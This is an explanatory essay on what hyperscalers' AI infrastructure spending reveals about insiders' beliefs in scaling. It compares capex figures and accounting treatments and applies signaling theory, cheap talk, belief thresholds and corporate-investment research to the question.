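# What AI Infrastructure Spending Reveals About Insiders' Beliefs in Scaling

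## Who is spending, on what, and why outsiders read it as evidence

AI infrastructure spending is the money companies put into the data centers, chips, networking gear and power equipment that AI models run on. Companies record most of it as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets that they charge against profit over several years. Most of the spending comes from five American companies: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capex at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. By the paper's figures, their planned capex for 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with roughly 1.5% for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the companies report worldwide totals, while the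 GDP figure covers only the US.

Many observers treat these sums as evidence about AI itself because they come from insiders, meaning people and companies with private information about AI models or their use. Insiders see how unreleased models perform and how fast customers' usage grows, while outsiders see finished products and press releases. But insiders also profit from optimism, which brings in investors, customers and recruits. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor give the example of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He had an incentive to talk up ever-larger models while OpenAI was raising money, and to talk them down once he ran a start-up with far less capital than its rivals. The three researchers also doubt that insiders know much more than everyone else. Several developers are close to the state of the art and some publish their models, so a lead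 in information lasts a few months at most, which is little help with a three-year forecast. That objection is stronger for models' abilities than for demand, because a cloud company can see orders that outsiders cannot.

A popular argument holds that spending is better evidence of insiders' beliefs than public statements, because statements put little at risk. Founders of AI companies have said for years that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is close, and a founder with a young company may be willing to risk everything on it. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, however, have established businesses to lose. They are buying hardware that loses its value within years, and the argument goes that only AI able to take over a good part of paid work could earn enough profit to repay the investment. Their finance departments can do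 the same calculation, so if they approved the budgets anyway, the argument concludes, they must expect AGI soon.

Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference. It means inferring what people believe or want from their choices, on the assumption that they choose in their own interest. Wachter and Wachter apply it more carefully by asking how large a jump in productivity would make the observed investment worthwhile. The popular version also assumes that the people who decide will suffer if the bet fails, that they have no other good reason to build, and that it would take AGI, rather than a large and useful software business, to make the data centers profitable.

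### Scaling, and the companies that pay for it

Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power (compute) and more data. In a 2025 essay for Fortune, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea, quotes its founding claim that performance followed a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small positive number, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same fraction. Steady progress therefore requires spending that grows exponentially, unless chips become cheaper or methods improve. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the tenth in an annual series, calls scaling and capex "inexorably intertwined". Marcus's objection, first published in March 2022, is that the quantities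 that improved so smoothly never measured genuine comprehension.

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. These plateau reports suggested that larger training runs were yielding smaller gains than expected. About a month later, Narayanan and colleagues accepted that developers had trained larger models and held them back, but thought it premature to declare scaling dead. The runs might have failed for technical reasons, such as difficulty coordinating several data centers, or the models might not have improved enough to release. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the nonprofit Epoch AI, took a middle position in TIME, arguing that every tenfold increase in scale requires new innovations, so scaling alone might not be enough.

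The reports concerned training, the process that builds a model. Inference is running the finished model for users, and its cost rises with every question they ask. Developers can also use extra compute during inference by letting a model work longer on an answer, and this became the favored route to improvement just as the doubts about training surfaced. Much of the same equipment can serve both purposes, which makes it harder to infer insiders' beliefs from the data centers they build. In *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*, Mathur quotes a Gartner analyst who attributes the growth in spending both to users wanting more inference and to training taking more compute than before.

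The five companies named above are hyperscalers, operators of very large data centers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle rent capacity to customers, while Meta builds largely for its own products. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models and rent much of their compute, so hyperscalers often rely on a lab's promise to buy capacity when they decide to build. Wachter and Wachter cite two such promises to Amazon for capacity on its own Trainium chips, about two gigawatts for OpenAI and up to five for Anthropic (data center capacity is usually measured by the electric power it draws). The categories overlap, since Alphabet and Meta also develop their own models. Chip vendors, above all Nvidia, supply the processors and earn their revenue when they sell them, regardless of what the data centers later earn.

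Alphabet gives an unusually clear breakdown of what its money buys. According to company remarks in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and network gear, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. None of the five companies discloses exactly how much of its capex is for AI. Amazon's total also covers warehouses and delivery. *Follow the CAPEX* puts that total at $78.7 billion for the same quarter, including $51.1 billion for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

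### How much, and by whose count

The table gives Wachter and Wachter's figures in billions of dollars. The last column shows the forecasts they collected in the first half of 2026.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
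| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Spending was flat until 2023, when it still went mainly to ordinary cloud computing, logistics and offices. It began to rise in 2024. The 2026 column is already out of date because capex guidance (a company's public forecast, which it may revise without penalty) changed during the year. By the end of October, Fitzgerald's tally of guidance for the four largest firms was $720–740 billion. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, puts Oracle's spending at $92.5 billion for its fiscal year to May 2027. Adding that to the middle of Fitzgerald's range gives about $820 billion for the five, though Oracle's figure covers a different twelve-month period.

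The Financial Times counted about $410 billion for four firms in 2025, more than Wachter and Wachter find for five. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) prints the newspaper's figure above a company table that adds up to only $360 billion for the same four. Most of the discrepancy seems to come from Microsoft, which the table lists at $65 billion. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its "2025" in both the table and Wachter and Wachter's paper leaves out the second half of the calendar year, when spending grew fast. If the Financial Times used roughly the same numbers for the other three companies, its figure for Microsoft must be about $115 billion.

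Leases also explain part of that difference. "Capital expenditure" is a managers' term with no fixed definition in US accounting rules, and companies disagree about whether to count finance leases, under which a company takes on most of the benefits and risks of owning an asset without buying it outright. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* points out this inconsistency. According to Epoch AI's notes on method, Microsoft includes new finance leases in the figure it announces, Meta includes repayments of lease principal, and Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases. For July to September 2025, Microsoft announced capex of $34.9 billion on its earnings call, which Tunguz quotes. Its filings for the same three months show $19.4 billion in cash capex, according to Wachter and Wachter.

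Epoch AI used company filings to add cash purchases to new finance leases for all five firms over the same calendar periods. By this measure, the firms spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, and their spending grew by about 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. This is probably the best series for judging growth. Wachter and Wachter's forecast implies a 98% rise in 2026, but part of that rise comes from comparing Microsoft's year ending in June 2025 with calendar 2026, which ends eighteen months later. The Financial Times' totals as of first-quarter earnings imply a 77% rise.

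Accounting definitions can also change a company's capex figure when its plans haven't changed much. In the summer of 2026, Microsoft's expected capex for the year fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion. CFO Dive traces the drop to an accounting change that turned some future finance leases into operating leases, which companies treat more like rent and leave out of capex. Microsoft's investment plans were largely unchanged, so the lower figure was not evidence that it had lost faith in AI.

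The total also depends on which companies are counted. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives a 2026 total of $828 billion for five firms. This is close to the five-firm sum above, but his fifth firm is SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, and he uses the top of each company's range. The research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, four of them Chinese, and gets $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Mathur reports Gartner's much broader count of worldwide AI infrastructure spending, which is $1.56 trillion.

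The company totals all leave out some spending. When a hyperscaler rents computing power from a smaller specialist such as CoreWeave, the payment counts as an operating cost rather than capex. Some of Oracle's customers buy their own chips and have Oracle operate them. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, at the height of construction, the equipment going into Oracle's data centers could be worth 1.3 to 2 times its reported capex.

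Two counts of spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026 nearly agree. The Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, put the total at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald put it at just over $210 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from Amazon, for which the Financial Times counted $75.8 billion and Fitzgerald counted $78.7 billion, including finance leases.

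Outsiders take these sums seriously in large part because of their size relative to the companies' own means. In the first nine months of 2026, the same four firms spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a report on a Turkish financial site. A year earlier, the gap was $144 billion. The spending also makes up a growing share of corporate investment. The five hyperscalers made 13% of all capital expenditure by companies in the S&P 500 index in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect 52% by 2028.

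### Sincere, about what, and right?

The popular argument passes quickly from spending to belief and from belief to fact. Three questions get lost on the way.

One question is whether insiders are sincere, and spending bears most directly on this one. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October 2026 that he had a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns". Any chief executive might say so, but the $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend this year is harder to dismiss.

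The spending does not by itself show what insiders believe about scaling, because a company with customers waiting for capacity can justify a new data center without any opinion on whether the next model will be much better than the last. Jassy based his case on customers, saying that inference already brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in either Amazon's or Google's third-quarter remarks. Meta expressed a different belief, about the cost of running models, when it told investors that it expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Executives may also hold private views that they would not air in front of shareholders.

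Insiders may also be wrong. Narayanan and colleagues recall that industry leaders were overoptimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade. Shareholders have not simply deferred to management. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. It is unclear how much of that fall was a reaction to the spending, because Alphabet had also missed its earnings forecasts and growth in its search business had slowed.

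Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An executive can sincerely expect AGI within three years, build for it, and be wrong. If another executive expects only more cloud customers and those customers arrive, the data centers will fill up, but outsiders will have learned nothing about AGI.

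## When a costly act reveals a belief

Insiders gain from sounding optimistic whether or not they are, so outsiders look for acts that a pessimist would not copy. The standard account of such acts is Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which he asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education.

### Spence's job market

The employer in Spence's example cannot see how productive an applicant is before hiring, and has little to go on except education. Less productive applicants are worth 1 to him and more productive applicants are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost a less productive applicant y, in money, time and effort, and a more productive applicant only y/2. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units is worth 2 and anyone with fewer is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Applicants then have no reason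 to choose any amount except zero or y*.

A less productive applicant nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so he doesn't buy it if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it, so he buys it if y* is below 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants buy education, and the employer's belief turns out to be right. If y* is 1.5, for instance, education would raise either applicant's wage by 1, which is worth it for someone who pays 0.75 but not for someone who pays 1.5. Education is then a costly signal, an act that reveals private information because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked that information.

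In the same model, applicants can also buy costly education that reveals nothing about their productivity. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. After paying for their education, less productive applicants keep 1.1 and more productive ones keep 1.3, so both groups buy it and the employer can't tell them apart. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, as opposed to a separating equilibrium, in which the groups act differently. (In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior.) In the survey *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) also describes partly revealing equilibria, in which some types of sender act alike and others do not.

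Spence also noted that the cost of education may fall with one kind of ability but not with another, so a degree can be informative for one job but not for another. Similarly, a new data center could reveal confidence in demand for cloud computing without revealing confidence in scaling. He added that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. A data center that earns a good return from ordinary customers has the same problem, because optimists and pessimists about scaling will both want one. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all raised their AI-related capex substantially from 2023, while Apple was an exception. The four companies' spending is consistent with all of them being optimistic about scaling, but also with a pooling equilibrium, in which optimists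 and pessimists invest alike.

### What free statements can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing to make, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative, because a listener who believes something false may act in a way that hurts the speaker too. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would enjoy a demanding job only when she could do it well, she has no reason to lie, and her employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it in any case, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so her employer learns nothing from the claim.

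Most speakers fall between these cases. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more the listener can learn.

A vague statement can be credible when an exact one is not, as an example with invented numbers shows. The head of an AI lab has a private estimate of the chance that scaling continues. He wants investors to believe a figure 10 points higher, but not much higher than that, because they would then expect results he cannot deliver. Investors start out thinking every estimate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If he states an exact figure, they will subtract 10 points, so he will add another 10, and so on. But if he says only "low" when his estimate is under 30% and "high" when it is over, investors will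 settle on the middle of the range, 15% or 65%. If his estimate is 20%, he wants them to believe 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so he honestly says "low". At exactly 30%, he wants them to believe 40%, which is halfway between the two, so he does not care which word he uses. If he wanted to move their belief by 25 points or more, investors could not trust even "low" or "high".

*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, shows that talk conveys nothing when the sender wants the same response whatever the facts are. A founder raising money for a larger training run comes close to this case. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners take the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" By that test, a founder who admits during a funding round that the next model is disappointing deserves more attention than one who calls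 it a triumph. Listeners need to ask the question again when the speaker's situation changes, as Sutskever's did when he left OpenAI for a start-up with less capital.

Companies also mix statements they can falsify without penalty with statements they can't. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) adds this mixture to Crawford and Sobel's model. An executive can predict superintelligence on an earnings call without penalty, but he risks legal action if he misstates the value of signed orders in a company filing. Capex guidance is closer to the earnings-call prediction, whereas cash already paid to a chip supplier is an action rather than a statement.

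### Spending for its own return

Job applicants in Spence's signaling model buy education because employers will see it. A company that buys servers to rent them out would do so even if no outsider ever heard of the purchase. Outsiders can still infer something from it, but they are then relying on revealed preference, which assumes that the company chose the servers for what they would earn. An act is a signal if it benefits the actor because of how observers respond, even if the actor doesn't intend it as one. Spence remarks that a student "need not think of himself as signaling".

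Dividends are a better corporate example of a signal than data centers. *A. Michael Spence*, the Nobel Prize organization's page about him, mentions later research on how companies may use dividends to show the stock market that they are profitable. A dividend brings in no customers, so much of its benefit to managers may come from the impression it makes. A founder who keeps shares she could easily sell also fits Spence's model more closely.

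Most capex belongs with revealed preference because the ordinary case for it needs no audience. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) judges hyperscalers' investment by a simplified payback condition:

AI revenue in a year ≥ capex / useful life + operating costs + cost of capital × invested capital

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years and costs $10 billion a year to run, and its cost of capital is 10%. In the first year, the equipment has to bring in $40 billion, made up of $20 billion for depreciation, $10 billion for operations and $10 billion for capital. Outsiders' opinion of the purchase doesn't affect this calculation, and scaling affects it only to the extent that better models bring in more revenue or make the equipment obsolete sooner. The paper also describes the spending as partly defensive, because a cloud company that stops investing may lose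 customers. This motive differs from confidence in scaling, but it also concerns the company's own business.

Some of the spending is surely for show. Announcing a very large, round spending figure years ahead may impress recruits and suppliers, and perhaps rivals. But until the company signs contracts, the announcement is closer to a costless statement than to an investment.

Capex is hard to read as revealed preference because a choice depends on what people want as well as on what they believe, and different combinations can lead to the same choice. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may overestimate the odds or may simply enjoy gambling. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference as unclear, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, lists an "argument from belief" as one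 of the two most common objections to it. To infer a company's belief from its capex, an outsider must know or assume what the company wants, what it would gain from success and what it would lose from failure. The popular argument from spending to AGI makes these assumptions without defending them.

The argument also relies heavily on the size of the spending. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats investment by the large technology firms as an "implicit forecast". It compares this investment with Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, which received roughly $500 million over a decade. The firms' annual spending is more than a hundred times that. The report cautions that the companies that invest most often also make the boldest forecasts, so their spending does not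 independently confirm those forecasts. It adds that a handful of very rich companies may have few comparably attractive places to put their cash. The comparison with Cyc does show that AI is now a serious business for its backers, but not whether they are 40% or 95% confident.

Biologists long argued over a similar mistake. Amotz Zahavi's Handicap Principle held that animals' signals are honest because they are costly: a strong deer grows oversized antlers to show that it can survive with them. Penn and Számadó call the idea erroneous in *The Handicap Principle* (2019). *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows that an honest signal can carry any cost in equilibrium, including a negative one, which means the signaler benefits from sending it even before anyone responds. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain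 honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) attributes honesty to the potential cost of cheating. These are models of animals, but the logic applies to companies. A data center can be profitable and still be informative, so the useful comparison is with what the same building would have cost a company that did not believe in it.

### A threshold of 37.5%

Suppose a project gains 100 if scaling continues and loses 60 if it stops, and the insider deciding whether to invest believes scaling will continue with probability p. The expected return is 100p − 60(1 − p), which is at least zero when p is at least 0.375. This value is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of success at which the investment is worth making for the insider. For any gain G and loss L, the threshold is L/(G + L).

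Someone who sees the project go ahead can conclude that p is at least 37.5%. The insider might be nearly certain that scaling will continue, or might put p at 40% and think it will more likely stop. An outsider who began by considering every value of p equally likely would raise his average estimate from 50% to about 69%, but would raise the chance that the insider is at least 90% sure from 10% to only 16%.

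If a decider weighs gains and losses evenly, the probability of success needed to justify a project depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. A project that gains 1,000 or loses 600 therefore has the same 37.5% threshold as one that gains 100 or loses 60. Size can matter only if the larger loss could ruin the company, because a cautious board would then demand a higher probability.

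In the same example, a pessimist with p = 20% expects to lose 28 on the project, while an optimist with p = 70% expects to gain 52. Spence's condition becomes relevant if investors assume that any company that builds is an optimist and reward it for that. A reward worth 10 still leaves the pessimist expecting a loss, so he stays out. If the reward is worth 40, he builds too, and investors can no longer distinguish him from the optimist, who would have built without any reward.

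### How far to update

Real companies do not follow the threshold so neatly. An optimist may lack the cash or the electricity for a new site, and a pessimist may have cloud customers waiting. Outsiders therefore have to think in terms of how often each kind of insider would spend. Let an optimist be someone who privately thinks that scaling will probably continue, and a pessimist someone who thinks it will probably stop. Bayes' rule, which Sobel's survey also uses to describe what the receiver of a signal should believe, is then:

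odds of an optimist after seeing spending = odds beforehand × (share of optimists who spend / share of pessimists who spend)

This example starts with even odds that a company is optimistic and assumes that optimists spend 95% of the time. If pessimists spend 20% of the time, seeing the company spend raises the odds to 95/20, or 4.75 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. If pessimists spend 80% of the time, the odds are about 1.19 to 1 and the probability rises only to 54%. The table also shows what an outsider should believe if the company does not spend.

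| Pessimists who spend | Ratio | Probability of an optimist if the company spends | Probability of an optimist if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% | 6% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show why two people can accept the same capex figures, agree that optimists nearly always build, and still draw very different conclusions if they disagree about what a pessimist in the same position would do. The conclusion also depends on the outsider's initial estimate. An outsider who initially saw only a 20% chance of an optimist would end at 54% even with the more favorable ratio of 4.75.

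In the lower row, restraint is more informative than spending, because a decision not to build moves the estimate by 30 points and a decision to build moves it by four. Apple's restraint is the most obvious example, but it has other explanations. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Apple does not rent out computing power. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* suggests that most companies in the index buy AI services from others, in which case their capex would largely not reflect their use of AI. A company can therefore think highly of AI without building the infrastructure itself.

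An outsider asking whether insiders in general were optimists can multiply the ratios from several companies' decisions only if each company decided on its own information. If two such decisions each had a ratio of 4.75, the combined odds would be about 22.6 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If one company was copying the other, its decision adds little evidence.

### Five conditions for a credible signal

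An outsider can check five conditions to judge how much a costly act reveals about a belief. Changing the base example shows what happens when several conditions fail.

The decision-maker must have private information. An insider who knows no more about scaling than a careful reader of published results may still reveal a belief by building, but that belief gives the reader no new evidence. A hyperscaler is more likely to have private information about its own orders than about the next generation of models.

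The person deciding must also bear the cost. An executive who gets the whole gain of 100 but bears only a third of the loss of 60 risks 20, so the chance of success he needs to justify the bet drops from 37.5% to about 17%. The company has spent just as much, but the decision reveals less about what he believes.

Spence requires the cost of an act to depend on the belief in question. The cost does depend on it in the base example, where the pessimist expects to lose 28 and the optimist expects to gain 52. If a reliable customer had instead agreed to pay for the building whatever happens to scaling, both would expect the same profit, and construction would reveal only that the builder trusts the customer to pay.

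The act must be hard to reverse. If the company can cancel when scaling falters and lose only 15, the threshold is 15/115, or 13%. A plan that is cheap to cancel is a weaker commitment than its headline total suggests, and a company that doubts scaling may sensibly choose one to keep its options open.

Finally, the insider must have no other motive strong enough to justify the act by itself. If the same data center earned 40 from ordinary cloud customers whether or not scaling continued, the threshold would fall to 12.5%. If it earned 60 from them, the threshold would be zero, and even an insider certain that scaling was over would lose nothing by building.

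## What studies of corporate investment say about managers' private information

Long before the AI boom, finance researchers tested whether a company's spending plans reveal what its managers know, mostly by studying share prices. If managers know more than investors about their company's prospects, investors should pay more for its shares when it announces an unexpectedly large budget.

### How share prices respond to a new budget

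McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, examined 658 announcements American companies made of their company-wide annual capital budgets between 1975 and 1981. Of these, 547 came from 285 industrial companies and 111 from 72 public utilities. The study excluded single projects, and also plans covering several years, which the researchers could not clearly class as increases or decreases. For each announcement, they compared the share's return over two days, the day the news appeared in print and the day before, with the average two-day return in the surrounding months.

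| Announcement | Number | Two-day return | Usual two-day return | Share of returns above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, increase | 427 | +1.21% | +0.19% | 62% |
| Industrial, decrease | 120 | −1.52% | +0.16% | 21% |
| Utility, increase | 83 | −0.09% | +0.15% | 41% |
| Utility, decrease | 28 | −0.13% | +0.16% | 32% |

Both industrial results were statistically significant and held up when McConnell and Muscarella excluded announcements that came with other company news, such as earnings. The utilities' returns were not statistically distinguishable from normal, as the theory predicts. Regulators set a utility's prices to let it earn roughly what investors require and no more, so a new power station adds nothing to the value of its shares.

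Industrial companies' share prices rose a lot for the sums involved. The average budget increase was less than 0.7% of the company's market value, while shares gained about one percentage point more than usual. The additional projects alone would justify that gain only if they were worth at least two and a half times their cost. Investors were probably also learning about later opportunities, or about how well the existing business was doing. McConnell and Muscarella could not rule out the second possibility, that companies spend more simply because current earnings are good. They thought it unlikely, because utilities' budgets should then have moved share prices too. The distinction matters for AI because investors can't learn anything about next year's models from a budget that reflects this year's cloud profits.

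In an exception to the pattern, shares fell by 0.55% when companies raised budgets meant mainly for exploration and development, most of it for oil and gas. Shares may have fallen because investors thought the companies were already drilling too much, perhaps because taxes and limits on dividends encouraged it. But a larger exploration budget could also mean that existing reserves were smaller than expected or that development had become more expensive. Shares rose by 2.27% when companies raised budgets that combined exploration with ordinary plant and equipment, which further weakens the evidence for overinvestment.

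The study's main weakness is that it treats any change from the previous budget as a surprise. When Scott Paper announced that it would spend more than $200 million, up from $147 million, investors may have expected most of the rise. Such errors usually make the measured effect smaller, so investors may have reacted more strongly to real surprises than the study found. Benefield's doctoral dissertation, *Announcements of changes in capital spending and management ownership of the firm*, used published forecasts from the research firm Value Line instead, but they captured investors' expectations no better. It also found no clear link between the share-price reaction and how much of the company its managers owned, which is mildly surprising if investors give more credence to managers who have their own money at risk.

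Expectations are easier to observe today because many companies issue capex guidance and analysts publish their own forecasts. But a higher figure is not always good news. In *Managerial Learning from Analyst Feedback to Voluntary Capex Guidance*, Bae, Biddle and Park (2020) give the example of investors who expect a company to spend 90 and think 100 would be best. Its shares should rise if it announces 95, and fall if it announces 80 or a figure far above 100. In their sample of US companies from 2009 to 2014, 72% of capex guidance came out with earnings, which makes it hard to tell which news moved the shares.

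Bae and colleagues also found that managers tend to adjust their guidance and spending toward analysts' forecasts. They interpret this as managers learning from analysts. If they are right, part of an increase in guidance may reflect what outsiders already thought, and an outsider who treats all of it as inside information counts some outsiders' opinions twice.

### Why visible investment can be too high

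Managers have a reason to choose a budget partly to influence investors. In *The Relationship between the Level of Capital Expenditures and Firm Value*, Trueman (1986) asked whether the size of an investment could signal what managers know when a company has to raise outside money for a project they understand better than investors do. *The Role of Capital Expenditures in Signalling Firm Value* presents a related model, in which the sole owner of a company can reveal everything she knows about its value through how much it invests. Investors value the company more highly when it spends more, but their valuation also depends on how many shares she keeps.

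Signaling can also make investment too low. In Miller and Rock's (1985) model of dividend announcements, a company may cut investment to pay out more and appear more profitable. *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1993) shows that the direction of the distortion depends on what investors can see. In its model, managers care about today's share price as well as the long-run one. They invest too little if investors cannot see how much the company invests, and too much if investors can see the amount but not how productive it is.

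An example with invented numbers shows how overinvestment arises. Suppose a company that invests I billion dollars gains qI − I²/2 billion dollars after costs, where q measures how productive its projects are. The manager knows whether the company is strong (q = 6) or weak (q = 4), but investors know only that the two are equally likely.

| Investment | Gain if strong | Gain if weak |
|---|---|---|
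| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 |

Managers who cared only about the long run would invest 6 in a strong company and 4 in a weak one. But suppose they give equal weight to the company's true gain and the gain investors expect, which determines today's share price. If investors took an investment of 6 as proof of strength, they would expect a gain of 18. The manager of a weak company could then invest 6 and average 12 (18 expected and 6 true). If he invested 4, investors would see that his company is weak and he would average only 8, so he copies the strong company.

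Investors who understand this no longer accept an investment of 6 as proof of strength. They expect a gain of 12 from any company that invests 6, halfway between the strong company's 18 and the weak company's 6. The strong company's manager now averages 15 instead of 18. If she invests 8 and investors accept that as proof of strength, the expected and actual gains are both 16, so she averages 16. The weak company's manager has nothing to gain by also investing 8. Investors would expect a gain of 16, but the actual gain would be 0, so he would average 8, the same as he gets by investing 4.

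The strong company invests 8 to set itself apart, although 6 would be most profitable, and this reduces its gain by 2. Investors in this example correctly expect a gain of 16. An outsider who assumed that the company had chosen the most profitable amount would correctly identify it as the strong one but overestimate its strength. The outsider would infer that q was 8 and the gain was 32, twice the real figure.

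Companies might prefer to avoid this contest by committing in advance to a maximum investment, whatever their prospects turn out to be. Almazan, Chen and Titman (2018) compare the two policies. The cap prevents overinvestment, but it also stops strong companies from investing more than weak ones. With the numbers above, a cap of 5 would produce an average gain of 12.5, compared with 12 when strong companies invest 8 and weak ones 4. The freedom to invest above the cap is more valuable when productivity differs more between companies.

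Hyperscalers fit Bebchuk and Stole's second case fairly well, because they report capex every quarter but outsiders can see little of what each data center earns. How large the distortion is depends on how much their managers care about the current share price, and there is no distortion if they don't care at all.

Managers may also invest to hide bad news. *Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives* (Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi, 2010) models a chief executive, paid in shares, who privately learns that her company's opportunities are growing more slowly. To hide this, she first puts money into unprofitable projects as a store of cash. Later she passes up good projects to pay the dividends that investors expect from a fast-growing company. Eventually the cash runs out and the share price collapses. An executive who learned that scaling had slowed might have a similar reason to stick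 to existing plans. However, the model doesn't carry over directly, because its investors see dividends but not investment, whereas investors watch hyperscalers' investment closely.

### What happens to heavy investors later

Over longer periods, heavy investment has been a bad sign for shareholders. Titman, Wei and Xie (2003), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, followed an average of 1,635 listed American companies a year, with returns from July 1973 to June 1996. They divided each company's capex by its sales and compared the result with its own average over the previous three years:

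abnormal investment = latest capex-to-sales ratio / average ratio over the previous three years − 1

A company that spent 15% of its sales on capex after averaging 10% would score 0.5. Each July, Titman and colleagues sorted the companies into five groups by this score and compared the two lowest groups with the two highest. After they adjusted for company size, recent share performance and the ratio of book value to market value, the low investors' shares returned about 2.0 percentage points a year more than the high investors'. With a further adjustment for risk, the gap was 2.3 points. The gap lasted five years and faded in the sixth, and more of it came from high investors doing badly than from low investors doing well. Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) found a similar pattern using growth in companies' total assets, a broader measure of expansion than capex.

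Titman and colleagues attribute the gap to managers who expand for their own benefit and to investors who are slow to recognize it. The timing supports this explanation, since the gap disappeared between 1984 and 1989, when hostile takeovers threatened managers who wasted money. Outside that period, companies that invested less outperformed in 15 of 17 years. The gap was also wider among companies with plenty of cash or little debt, whose managers had more freedom to spend, but this difference was only marginally significant.

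About 24% of the first-year gap in returns arose in the 12 trading days around quarterly earnings announcements, which make up only about 5% of trading days. That looks more like shareholders being disappointed by results than like them accepting lower returns because companies that invest heavily are safer. If lower risk explained the gap, it should build up smoothly over the year.

Accounting profits also give a mixed picture. *The near‐term financial performance of capital expenditures* covers American manufacturers from 1976 to 1989 and finds that higher capex preceded higher earnings among companies that avoided later losses, but lower earnings among those that went on to make losses. Outsiders cannot know which group a company belongs to when it invests.

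These results are compatible with the favorable first reactions that McConnell and Muscarella found, partly because the two studies measured different things. McConnell and Muscarella used plans that had made the news, and Titman and colleagues point out that companies tend to publicize the investments they expect investors to like. Titman and colleagues used the actual spending of all the companies in their sample, whether or not it had been announced. They also found that shares did well in the years when companies raised their spending, although a high share price may make it easier to invest.

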